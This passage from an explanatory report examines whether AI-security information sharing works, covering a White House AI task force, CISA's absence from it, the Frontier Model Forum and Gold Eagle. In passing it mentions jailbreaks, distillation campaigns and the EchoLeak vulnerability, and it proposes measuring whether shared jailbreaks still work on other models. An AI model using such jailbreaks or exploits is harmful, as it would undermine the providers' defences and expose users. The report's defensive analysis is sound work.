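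CISA has had no visible part in the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA has spent years building relationships with these operators and has the forms, staff and legal channel for receiving their reports. A new group would have to win the operators' trust and tell them which body to call.

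The administration has answered such concerns in general terms. The task force says it will make sure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, and Trump's announcement gives it the job of coordinating the government's work with industry. Neither statement explains why CISA, which normally does this work, has no visible role. In the administration's favour, CISA contributes to Gold Eagle, and a group close to the president may settle disputes between departments faster than an agency could. CISA also lacked a permanent director when the task force began. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, had a Senate hearing on 19 November.

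### Evidence that sharing changes defences

There is very little public evidence that any of these channels has led a provider to change its defences against attacks on AI. The most direct statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which says shared information "has supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer and more secure. The Forum names no company, attack or change, and it has an interest in showing that its exchange works. MITRE's incident sharing scheme has published no such results. Gold Eagle's officials say they are already prioritising patches, but these are repairs to software rather than changes to defences against attacks on AI.

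Anthropic's report on distillation provides a little indirect evidence, because other companies' observations supported its attribution of the campaigns. This does not show that another supplier blocked an account as a result.

The evidence is much better for warnings that researchers send directly to the affected company. Such warnings led OpenAI and Google to change their interfaces and Microsoft to fix the EchoLeak vulnerability. These companies knew the attacks worked on their own products and could fix those products. A general warning through a sharing centre has neither advantage, because each recipient must first find out whether the attack applies to its system.

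The channels may be working despite the lack of public examples, since members promise confidentiality and a supplier has little reason to publicise a gap it has just closed. But the channels could publish figures without exposing anyone. The Forum could report what share of the jailbreaks one member submits also work on other members' models, and how many still work a month later. It could also run the same jailbreaks against models from companies outside the exchange, to estimate how much improvement would have happened without sharing. A centre that deals with fraudulent accounts could measure how long a network banned by one supplier continues to operate at the others.

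Until such figures exist, the mail-order company should treat a supplier's membership of an exchange as a minor point in its favour. It can learn more by asking the supplier to describe one change it made because of an outside warning, and to say how many days the change took.
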